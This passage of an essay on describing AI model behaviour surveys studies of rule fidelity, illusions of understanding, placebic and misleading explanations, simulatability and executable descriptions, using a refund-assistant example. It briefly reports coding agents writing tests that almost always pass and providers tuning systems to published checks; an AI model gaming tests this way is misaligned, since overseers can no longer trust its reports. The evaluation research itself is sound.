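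*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how fidelity changes with the length of a rule, for rules describing small language models trained to make yes-or-no judgements about texts. Each rule adds up weighted variables named after words. A variable is active if the classifier's internal activity points to its word, even if the word isn't in the text. For example, "amazing" was active for a comment that contained "soooo". Averaged over six tasks, fidelity (agreement with the classifier's answers) was 76.7% with one variable, 81.1% with two and 88.8% with 16. Always giving the classifier's most common answer would have scored about 54%, so the first variable added more than the other 15 together.

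Gao and colleagues also built rules of the same kind that only check whether particular words appear in the text. This comparison shows how much the curve depends on the language:

| Task | Most common answer | 16 words in the text | 16 internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 95.3% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 90.5% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 89.5% |
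| Sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 84.3% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 75.0% |

Sixteen words are nearly enough to describe the spam filter, since spam tends to contain words like "cash" and "click". They describe the toxicity classifier poorly, and sarcasm is difficult even with the internal variables.

An observer with black-box access can't read those variables, so Gao and colleagues trained a separate network, with 33 million parameters, to predict them from the text. With extra training on the classifier's verdicts, this network and the 16-variable rule together reached 93.3% fidelity, higher than the rule reached with the real variables. But the network got about 4 of the 16 variables wrong on average. It seems to have learned to make errors that pushed the rule towards the classifier's answer.

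A network of the same size with no variables and no rule reached 92.8%, and the difference wasn't significant on any task, so most of the fidelity came from the network, not the rule. The 16 names and weights would fit on an index card, but the network that extracts the variables from the text takes up more than 500 million bits at 16 bits per parameter.

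## Descriptions that persuade without being accurate

A short description can be easy to read without helping people predict what a model will do. Suppose the shop tells its staff that the refund assistant "weighs the details of every claim and reaches a balanced decision". Staff may feel more confident about predicting what will happen to a claim for an £80 lamp, but their predictions will be no more accurate. Testers can't detect this illusion of understanding if they only ask readers whether a description was clear or helpful.

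### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

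Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that after trying to explain how a zip works, people reported knowing less about how snow forms as well as about zips. At least part of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence, although the usual interpretation is that trying to explain a zip shows people what they don't know about zips. Self-ratings, high or low, are weak evidence of what someone understands, so a study also needs questions with right answers.

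Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, included such questions when they looked for the same illusion in people who read AI explanations. Their model estimated the risk that a borrower would default, using seven facts about the borrower. Online participants first spent five minutes looking at 16 loan applications and the model's predictions. They then had up to ten minutes with explanations that coloured each fact red or blue, depending on whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. Finally, they wrote an account of how the model behaves, answered eight questions about its predictions, and saw their results. A smaller group did the same under a moderator's supervision, but without the stage before the explanations. Both groups rated their understanding from 1 to 7 along the way:

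| Stage | Online (107 people) | Supervised (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | not measured |
| After seeing explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing an account | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering the questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |
| Correct answers out of 8 | 2.66 | 2.85 |

Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average, so participants had learned something, but much less than they thought. After seeing their results, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before reading any explanations. Chromik and colleagues didn't test participants' predictions before showing them the explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations improved accuracy. The initial rise in ratings could also come partly from spending more time with the model.

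Writing an explanation lowered the supervised group's ratings but barely changed those of the online group, who spent less time on it. The online group was also more confident in its answers, although slightly fewer of those answers were right. For readers in a hurry, a few prediction questions with answers may be a better warning than asking them to explain the model in their own words.

The task was difficult partly because each explanation covered a single loan, while the questions required a general account of the model. One participant concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that gender also mattered. Readers of exemplars overgeneralise in a similar way.

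### Explanations with nothing in them

A description can raise trust even if it contains no information. In a well-known social psychology experiment, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed if she said it was because she had to make copies, which doesn't explain why she should go first.

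Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on a mock-up of a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used the app to plan meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw real ones about calories and nutritional values, and ten saw placebic explanations, which are worded like reasons but add no information, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

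| Number of people who | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood how the app processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight of the ten people with placebic explanations felt they understood how the app worked, although the explanations didn't tell them how it worked. The effect on their choices is less certain. If four of the twenty people in the first two groups would have chosen the salad anyway, there is about a 9% chance that all four would have been in the same group. One placebic explanation also included the claim that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That is poor evidence, but it is a reason to choose the salad, and the four people who chose it said they wanted the best result.

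*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people who trust a source may mistake its shallow explanations for deep ones. If so, a vague sentence about a model's behaviour could be more misleading in the provider's official documentation than in a customer's review.

Empty or implausible explanations don't always increase trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people an AI's predictions and asked them to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations (plausible but unfaithful) than when it gave none. Participants tended to go with their own intuition. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, an image-classification experiment by Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations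 made little sense to them.

Readers may therefore judge a description partly by whether it matches how they would make the decision themselves. This puts accurate descriptions of odd behaviour at a disadvantage. The program that Tey and Jiang found for Gemini's advice on houses rejects any house too close to a school. If Gemini does this, a version without that condition would be less accurate, but many readers would find it more believable.

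### Faithful rules that mislead

A description can also mislead readers when almost all its predictions are correct. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) shows that this is possible even with perfect fidelity. Input features are often correlated, so rules can predict a model's outputs well without mentioning the features it uses.

For example, suppose that another shop's assistant declines every claim from customers in one poor district and approves all others. The assistant receives each customer's postcode and the date they opened their account. Of every 1,000 claims, 200 come from the district, and 190 of those are from customers with accounts less than a year old. Only 10 of the other 800 claims come from customers with such new accounts. Now consider this rule list:

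1. If the account is less than a year old, decline the claim.
2. Otherwise, approve it.

The rules are wrong about the 10 customers in the district with older accounts and the 10 customers elsewhere with new ones, so their fidelity is 0.98. A lawyer checking the assistant for discrimination needs to know whether a customer from the district would have got a refund with a different postcode. The lawyer would probably find the rules reassuring, and would then be wrong about this.

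Lakkaraju and Bastani built a method that deliberately produces misleading rules by favouring features that users consider relevant and leaving out those they consider problematic. In a user study with experts in law and criminal justice, these rules misled participants into trusting a problematic model. Rules can therefore mislead people even when they are precise and pass an ordinary fidelity test.

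A tester with black-box access can expose the problem by varying the correlated features independently. Suppose the tester writes equal numbers of claims with each combination of postcode and account age. The rules then match the assistant's decisions on only half the claims, because they fail whenever the two features point to different decisions. But the tester has to suspect first that postcode matters, and nothing in the rule list suggests that it does.

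A doctoral thesis by Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities that are easy to confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, useful if it helps them achieve their goals, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. The account-age rules are plausible, and useful for forecasting the cost of refunds, but they don't reflect how the assistant decides. A behaviour description doesn't have to explain a model's inner workings, but readers will often use it to predict what would happen if the input changed. Whoever writes the description should either test it on such changes or warn readers not to use it that way.

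### Do models' own explanations help?

In one common design for simulatability experiments, a reader sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a related question. The reader does this first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used this design with yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The models explained their answers either by reasoning step by step beforehand or by justifying them afterwards. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

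With the explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could well be chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model's behaviour, but their results are much better evidence that explanations make people more confident. Some of that confidence may have come from seeing the same question again, and testing a placebic explanation would have shown how much.

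The volunteers did especially badly on questions that replaced an assumption, such as whether a French president would visit Berlin if there were no king. They were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, while random guessing would give 50%.

Readers' written reasons show that an explanation helped when it gave a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. Other explanations gave a vivid detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a reader inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth include this among the cases where a persuasive explanation led readers to abandon a correct prediction.

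Language models acting as judges gained far more than the volunteers did. Accuracy, averaged over the kinds of follow-up question, rose by about 31 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. But the judges could decline to predict, so part of the gain probably came from making more predictions. The explanations also made the judges less likely to repeat the model's original answer when that answer was wrong, which suggests the text contained some useful information.

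The language model was a poor substitute for human readers in this experiment. Its yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time on the questions they answered, with or without explanations. A description that helps a language model make predictions may therefore give little help to the staff who have to rely on it.

### Information about the task or about the model?

Hong and Roth's later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds of explanation. Three small language models answered 1,204 questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini read explanations of their answers and predicted how each model would answer another question about the same passage. The models wrote some of the explanations themselves. Others came from feature attribution, which identifies the parts of the input that most influenced an answer, in this study by altering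 the input and observing how the output changed. A template put the result into words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by a quotation.

| Explanation | Average gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning before it answered | 21.5 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted | 13.8 |
| The most influential sentence and words, quoted | 8.6 |
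| The model's justification after it answered | 3.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | 2.1 |
| The most influential words, quoted | −0.3 |

The quoted sentence helped far more than the fluent rewrite, possibly because the rewrite was a single concise sentence that left out part of the original. Adding the influential words to the quoted sentence made it less helpful, so extra detail can also distract. The models' step-by-step reasoning helped most, but in the earlier study it did no better than a justification written afterwards, so its advantage may depend on the task.

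To test whether the reasoning gives the reader information about the model or about the passage, the researchers used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the benefit therefore remained when the reasoning came from a different model. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question was when that office was founded. Any careful reader of the passage could have supplied the same information.

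A machine reader can also predict a model's answers well without any information about the model. The readers that Poché and colleagues tested in September 2026 scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only the task and the class names. The model was wrong in half of the test cases, so the readers must have matched at least 40% of its errors, probably because language models often make the same mistakes.

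Adding explanations improved the scores slightly for three of the four readers. Scores improved most clearly on a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the readers could rely less on their own judgement. Explicitly telling the readers to imitate the model generally lowered their scores. All four readers were fairly small models, with at most 15 billion parameters, and answered without a reasoning stage. Stronger readers might make better use of a description, or they might need one even less.

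Poché and colleagues found that hiding the class names, an obvious remedy, creates a different shortcut. Suppose a classifier sorts biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, and the tester calls these Class 0, Class 1 and Class 2. The reader then needs the description to work out what the classes mean. Poché and colleagues wrote a baseline explanation that only names the original class, for example by associating Class 2 with "surgeon". It contains nothing about how the model behaves, yet it scored higher than every real method they tested with it, because a reader who knows which class is which can sort the biographies unaided. Removing the word "surgeon" wouldn't solve the problem, because "performs operations" also identifies the class.

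### Controls for a test of readers

These shortcuts would also affect a test of the refund description. Someone who has never seen a description might guess that the assistant approves everything, and would be right about 70.3% of messages. A reader who scores 75% with a description has therefore gained less than five percentage points from it. To find out what produced the gain, a tester can give other readers one of these substitutes:

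| What the comparison group receives | If they predict just as well |
|---|---|
| No description | Readers already knew enough to make the predictions |
| A placebic description, such as "It weighs the details of every claim" | The real description adds nothing beyond having something to read |
| A description of another shop's assistant | The description helps with refund assistants in general, not this one |
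| Only the meanings of any coded labels | The description helps by revealing the labels |

Eiband and colleagues recommend the placebic comparison because otherwise a study can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the psychological effect of receiving an explanation. The comparison matters most when a study measures confidence. If a placebic description makes readers as confident as the real one does, readers' confidence isn't evidence that the real description is good.

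The tests also need to include enough cases where the model does something readers wouldn't expect. For a classifier, those are mainly its mistakes. The refund assistant has no answer key, so its tests should instead include more legal threats, large claims and middle-band claims. Because this changes the query distribution, the tester should report accuracy on these cases separately from accuracy on ordinary messages.

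Confidence is easier to interpret if readers state it as a probability. The tester can then calculate

overconfidence = average stated probability of being right − share of predictions that are right

Suppose readers with no description say they are 65% sure on average and get 70% of their predictions right. After reading that the assistant "reaches a balanced decision", they say they are 85% sure and still get 70% right. They have gone from 5 percentage points underconfident to 15 points overconfident. The 1-to-5 ratings in Hong and Roth's study show that confidence rose, but can't show whether people were too confident or not confident enough to begin with.

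### Correct claims beside false prose

Some descriptions combine prose with claims that a computer can check, and readers may assume that if the claims pass, the prose is accurate too. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) show in *Decodable but Not Faithful* that this assumption can be badly wrong. They trained small language models to describe short programs using both structured tags and a sentence or two of explanation.

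One of the programs was a selection sort, which puts a list in order by repeatedly finding the smallest remaining item. The model correctly tagged it as a working program that uses no significant extra memory and has a running time that grows with the square of the list's length. But the prose beside the tags, though fluent, described a different program. It read "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave a running time proportional to the list's length.

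This was typical of the examples the researchers reviewed. The prose gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, whereas random guessing among the three possible answers would be right in 33%. A model that had already learned to write English did no better than one trained from scratch.

The false prose is no surprise, because Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the models on explanations that didn't match the programs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often ordinary language models make such errors. It tested whether another part of the training could correct the prose. That part rewarded the model when a simple classifier could read the correct facts from its internal activity while it processed the explanation. The classifier succeeded 98.6% of the time, but the prose never improved, even when the researchers made this reward 10,000 times as important. The reward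 affected the model's internal activity but didn't directly influence its choice of words.

The practical risk in describing the refund assistant is misleading commentary. Suppose an author publishes the Python program with a note that "the assistant is stricter with repeat customers". The program doesn't use a customer's history, so it could match every decision in a test even if the note were false. Many shop managers would read only the note. A tester therefore has to check the prose separately, for example by turning each sentence into a prediction and comparing it with what the program and the assistant do.

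### Which language misleads most?

Nobody seems to have compared the four languages by describing the same model in each and measuring readers' confidence and accuracy. Most of the studies above used explanations of single outputs, and people may respond differently to a general description of a model.

The closest comparisons cover only two or three forms of description. In van der Waa and colleagues' experiments with insulin advice, rules made people feel better informed without improving their predictions. In Siu and colleagues' study, people who read logical formulas were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. These results give no reason to think a formal language protects readers from overconfidence.

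All four languages can mislead readers by leaving out the feature that matters. The account-age rules would be just as misleading if written as a sentence or a short program, and an author could choose exemplars in which every refused customer has a new account. Code has the added weakness that readers who can't program have to rely on someone else's explanation of it.

Prose is probably the easiest description language to misuse, because a sentence can sound informative without predicting anything. For example, "It reaches a balanced decision" is compatible with any reply the assistant might give. A program or a complete rule list has to return an output for each input it covers, so a tester can check whether that output is right. An exemplar at least records something the model did.

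A direct comparison wouldn't be especially difficult. Researchers could write accurate, placebic and misleading descriptions of the same assistant in prose, but only accurate and misleading ones in code, rules and exemplars, because placebic versions are harder to write in those languages. Each reader would see one description, predict the assistant's decisions and give a probability for each prediction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy, the researchers would need about 360 independent predictions per description. At eight predictions per reader, that means at least 45 readers per description, and somewhat more in practice, because one reader's predictions tend to be right or wrong together.

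## Should descriptions be required to run?

An obvious remedy for vague descriptions such as "It reaches a balanced decision" is to accept only executable ones. The argument for this has three premises:

1. If people rely on a claim about a model, others should be able to test it.
2. Only executable descriptions allow automatic testing.
3. Authors can write the behaviours that matter in executable form, at a usable length.

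If all three are true, a regulator or customer who commissions a behaviour description should require it to run.

Finance offers a precedent. The SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, proposed that issuers of asset-backed securities, which pay investors from pools of loans, file the payment rules as Python source code along with the prospectus. According to Financial Planning, a trade magazine, the aim was to let investors run their own evaluations and depend less on third parties. *Taking the Plunge* (2010), a response by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, objected to the difficulty, cost and potential liability. RMA, a risk-management association, supported the requirement in a comment letter but argued that a simple declarative description would be even more useful because investors would understand it more easily. The rule was still only a proposal in April 2015, when SEC staff discussed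 it with the company Intex Solutions, according to a memo by Cheng (2015).

That should have been an easy case, because the payments follow a written contract and a programmer can check the code against it. A chatbot has no such contract, so anyone describing its behaviour has to infer it from its replies.

### Testing by others

The shop's lawyer might rely on the sentence "It passes legal threats to a human" when deciding how to handle complaints. The lawyer can't tell whether the sentence is true by rereading it, and whoever wrote it may be mistaken or have a stake in the answer. It is hard to object to somebody else being able to check.

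The main worry is that a model's provider could tailor its system to a published test. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) and *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) present programs that grade texts, and both warn that developers could tune their systems to the programs' rules. If every test message about a legal threat contained the words "legal action", the shop could pass by adding a filter for those two words. A tester can mostly avoid this by publishing the method but writing new messages each time. Independent testers need to be able to run the test, but the shop doesn't need to see the messages in advance.

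### Can a computer test prose?

Code can expose an error that a reader of prose would miss. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a program that merges overlapping intervals. A comment in the program states that the intervals should be sorted before merging. The program does sort them, but by their end points instead of their start points. Many readers would accept that the program does what the comment requires. A one-line check that compares the start points fails when the program receives the intervals 10–20 and 1–100.

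Code also runs quickly. Yin and colleagues note that a tester can check a description in code on millions of cases. In Dhole and colleagues' experiments, the fastest grading programs took about 0.009 seconds per item, while a language model applying criteria written in prose took 1.7 seconds.

Code is easier to repair, too. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) built committees of small programs that choose the better of two chatbot replies. Some of the programs gave extra marks for bullet points and numbered lists. After a coding agent removed these bonuses, adding such formatting to a reply changed the verdict 14% of the time, down from 23%. The repair was only partly successful, because the reply with added formatting now won 53% of the time, up from 49%.

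Descriptions that can't be run can still be tested automatically. An LLM judge can check whether a reply fits a sentence in the description, and a simulator, a language model that reads the description and predicts outputs, can test the whole description. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' prose explanations of themselves helped a simulator predict their behaviour across seven domains.

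Defenders of the requirement can reply that such a test inherits the errors of the model that runs it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) provides good evidence for this. It used five simulators of different strengths to test explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A tester with a weak simulator would have approved explanations that a tester with a strong one would have rejected.

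Judges do better with narrow questions. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 marked proposed software changes against small, self-contained criteria, five times each. It gave the same verdict every time on 98 of 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 91 of 100 written by a weaker model. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) measures accuracy by comparing judges' verdicts with 2,458 human labels.

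An executable description removes doubt about what it predicts, but not about what the model did. For example, a program describing a shop's refund assistant returns "approve", while the assistant itself writes "Oh, what a shame about the mug! I've sent your £20 back." Before a tester can compare the two, a person or a judge has to decide whether the assistant's reply counts as an approval, as a judge does in Chaudhary and colleagues' Lumos programs. The shop could check its payment records instead, but an observer with black-box access can't.

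### How much can deterministic checks capture?

The premise that authors can write the important behaviours in code is an empirical claim. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested a similar claim. A language model wrote small sets of Python checks to predict whether GPT-4.1's outputs on four benchmarks were labelled as successes or failures.

The search starts with up to three sets of checks. At each of 20 steps, it picks a set based on accuracy, with a penalty for extra functions and a bonus for sets it has rarely tried. It then shows a language model some of the outputs that the set misjudged. The model diagnoses the errors and writes up to three revised sets.

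The final sets had one to six functions. The table shows their F1 scores (0 to 100) for the five language models that ran the search. The last column shows how the best set did, unchanged, on another model's answers to the same questions.

| Benchmark | Worst of five | Best of five | Best set on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 51.5 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
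| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench (multi-step use of software tools) | 54.0 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 39.5 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

GPT-4.1 solved 37% of the AIME problems. If F1 is averaged over successes and failures, a useless check that rejected every answer would score 38.8, and three of the five searches began at that score. Always giving the more common verdict would score between 38 and 40 on each of the four benchmarks. The best sets score far higher, but the worst sets for LiveCodeBench and IFBench do no better.

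The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka chose each set and the search settings using the same labelled outputs on which they report its score. AIME had only 60 outputs.

A bigger problem for the premise is that the checks depend on more than code. A language model first reads each output and fills in fields for the Python code, such as the final answer. The best AIME set then checks whether that answer matches a "reference answer". The comparison is deterministic, but the code can't solve a hard mathematics problem, so the reference answer has to come from somewhere else. In the IFBench set, the code can check much more by itself, because it can count words or paragraphs directly. But that set covers more than 20 kinds of instruction, so even a handful of functions can be a lot to read.

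Programs can sometimes replace judgements that seem to need a reader. Dhole and colleagues had language models turn criteria such as coherence and emotional appeal into Python, then tested whether the resulting scores picked the better of two texts. On the quality of arguments, the best of nine versions was right 91% of the time, compared with 90% when GPT-5.5 chose directly. The figures for general helpfulness were 75% and 79%. On health advice they were 53% and 64%, so the best program barely beat chance. Code may not be the reason, because a smaller language model that applied the health criteria in prose scored 52%.

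Length is a more serious obstacle. Agichtein and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that grade how relevant a document is to a search query. Each query got three programs of about 70 lines, at a total cost of $0.17 to $0.49, and the method averaged their grades. On some collections of web passages, the programs' grades matched those of human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5's did. On COVID-19 research, their agreement was lower, at 0.51 against 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

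These programs worked only because each one covered a single query. One program for all queries did much worse. At 210 lines per query, 50 queries need about 10,000 lines, and people ask chatbots about far more than 50 subjects. The programs also missed answers that were worded unexpectedly. For the query "what is cold bridging", the human assessor gave 2 out of 3 to a passage that described anything in a wall other than insulation as a bridge for heat and cold. All three programs gave it 0 because they looked for phrases such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge".

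The studies of grading programs and checks measure how well code imitates a judgement about a text, not how well it predicts a model's reply. Still, they suggest the premise is true for decisions, formats and narrow subjects, and false for many of the other things a chatbot does.

### Does a program that calls a judge still run?

The usual way to handle tone is to let the program call an LLM judge. Huang and colleagues show that this can work well. Their committees of fewer than 20 programs matched people's preferences 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with extended thinking. Passing the uncertain cases to a small language model was often more accurate than using either the programs or the model alone, and most combinations were most accurate when the model handled 32% to 42% of cases.

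A program with judge calls does run, in the sense that it returns a prediction for every input. But if any judge call is acceptable, so is this:

```python
def predict(message):
    return judge(message,
        "The refund assistant weighs the details of every claim and "
        "reaches a balanced decision. What will it do with this one?")
```

If a description can run by calling a language model as a judge, an author could make any prose executable, even an empty description, and the requirement would exclude nothing. If judge calls aren't allowed, the requirement excludes descriptions of tone and much else. Even in scientific programming, *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) uses language models for six of its eight measures of quality, including readability, and purely deterministic checks for only two.

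A workable rule could let a description use a model as a judge, but only for yes-or-no questions about one property of one text, such as "Does this message mention legal action?" The rest of the program would determine what follows from the answer. The judge should preferably be a model with published weights, since a company can change or withdraw a commercial one. A tester could measure how much the description depends on its judge by substituting another and comparing the predictions.

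### Programs that run and are wrong

Even if authors could write everything in code, a program that runs may be false of the model. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) shows how easily a test can confuse running with being true of the model. A language model explains its answer to a question as a series of steps, leaving out the answer and any intermediate results. An independent executor, which combines GPT-4o-mini with tools such as arithmetic solvers, then follows the steps without seeing the question. If it reaches the correct answer, the explanation counts as trustworthy, even though the model may have reached its own answer another way.

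"Correct" here means correct for the question, whatever the model answered. GPT-4.1-nano got 65 of 200 questions wrong on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. For about 16 of those, the executor reached the right answer by following the model's explanation. Some of these may be lucky guesses, but TRUE counts all of these explanations as trustworthy even though they lead to answers the model didn't give. An accurate account of a mistake would fail the test, because following it would reproduce the mistake.

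The refund shop would make the same error if it tested a program against its written policy. The program could pass every test and still describe the assistant poorly, because the assistant often departs from the policy.

An accurate explanation can also fail to run. On grade-school mathematics problems, the executor recovered 98.1% of the answers that GPT-4o-mini had got right. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several articles, it recovered only 38.5%. Yang points out that these questions depend on knowledge the steps don't contain. "Find the film's director, then the director's birthplace" may accurately describe how someone answered a question, but an executor that lacks those facts can't use it.

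Some code runs but is uninformative. Le-Anh and colleagues asked code-writing models to add checks to correct programs. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 90% of the checks were valid code and 63% held when the correct program ran, but the score for rejecting faulty versions was 26%. A typical useless check was that a list has a length of at least zero, which is as uninformative as describing a model's behaviour with "It reaches a balanced decision".

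Finally, requiring descriptions to run rewards authors for describing whatever is easiest to code. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose ten criteria that programs could express, which is sensible for building a fast judge. An author who had to describe the refund assistant in deterministic code would probably do the same and submit its decision rules. Those rules could have near-perfect fidelity and still omit the evasive refusals that customers complain about.

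### Three weaker requirements

Most of the benefit of executable descriptions comes from being able to show when they are wrong. A commissioner can ask for this property directly, in at least three ways.

**Every claim has a test.** The author can use any description language but has to attach to each claim a procedure, a sample and a result that would refute it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes something similar for specifications. Its contracts combine code with judge-marked criteria and return "pass", "fail" or "indeterminate", so the tester doesn't have to choose between pass and fail when a judge can't decide.

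For the refund assistant, the statement "It approves 70% of claims between £50 and £100" could come with a test of 200 random claims in that price range, which passes if the assistant approves 127 to 153 of them. If the statement is true, the test will pass about 96% of the time. An assistant that really approves 60% would also pass about 17% of the time. Doubling the sample, and narrowing the passing range to match, would cut that chance to about 1%. The statement about tone could come with a judge's question and some human labels.

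Authors could still write tests that almost always pass. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) lists ways coding agents do this, such as checking a result's format but not its value, or using inputs so simple that faulty code passes. A refund test that used only £10 and £500 claims would have the second fault. Le-Anh and colleagues' method suggests requiring each test to fail on a deliberately altered model. The test of the £50 limit, for example, should reject an imaginary assistant whose limit is £60.

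Requiring descriptions to run would show that "It reaches a balanced decision" is too vague, because any altered assistant would pass an honest test of it. It wouldn't reveal a missing exception, because a claim the author never made has no test. Testing would take several hundred messages and perhaps a day of the author's time.

In a description with a runnable core, the author writes the assistant's decisions as a program, describes the rest in prose, and includes real exchanges that the program got wrong as counterexamples. A tester can then compare the program with the assistant on any message, including kinds that the author never considered. If the program lacked a rule for legal threats, testing about 1,500 random messages would probably reveal the omission, and the first failure would become a new counterexample.

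A runnable description takes more work than prose because somebody has to write and maintain the code, and writing it forces choices that prose leaves open. The Uehiro Centre describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each independently wrote software to issue speeding tickets from a car's recorded speeds. Robohub reports that even this simple rule required unexpected decisions. The author of the refund program, for example, would have to decide how to count vouchers. The assistant may count them differently, but the tester can at least find out. According to Yin and colleagues, someone may also understand a black box well and still fail to write correct code for it.

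One option is to write the description in ordinary prose and publish the test with it, including the judge or simulator, its exact instructions, how the messages were sampled and the number of repetitions. This option takes the author the least work. Other testers can rerun the procedure, or change the judge and see whether the result holds. But if everyone uses the published judge, everyone repeats its errors, and a lenient judge can still pass a vague sentence.

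The table shows how each requirement would deal with four faults in a description of the refund assistant.

| Fault | Every claim carries a test | Runnable core | Prose with a published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It reaches a balanced decision" | Exposes it, if the test has to reject an altered assistant | Misses it in the gloss | May miss it if the judge is lenient |
| No mention of legal threats | Misses it, unless another claim's test happens to include one | Exposes it with about 1,500 random messages | Exposes it with a similar sample, if the simulator predicts decisions reliably |
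| "It is stricter with repeat customers" (false) | Exposes it | Misses it in the gloss | Exposes it only if the sample includes repeat customers |
| "Its tone is curt" (false) | Exposes it, if the judge is accurate | Misses it in the gloss | Exposes it, if the judge is accurate |

The runnable core misses three of the four faults because they are in the gloss, and attaching a test to each sentence there would fix this. For the refund shop, using both code and tests is probably worth the effort, because the decisions involve money and fit in a few lines of Python, and the tone needs only a couple of sentences and a judge checked against human labels. A program covering most of a general chatbot's behaviour would be far too long, so it makes more sense to require a test for every claim and ask for code only where the model makes a definite decision, such as whether to refuse a request.
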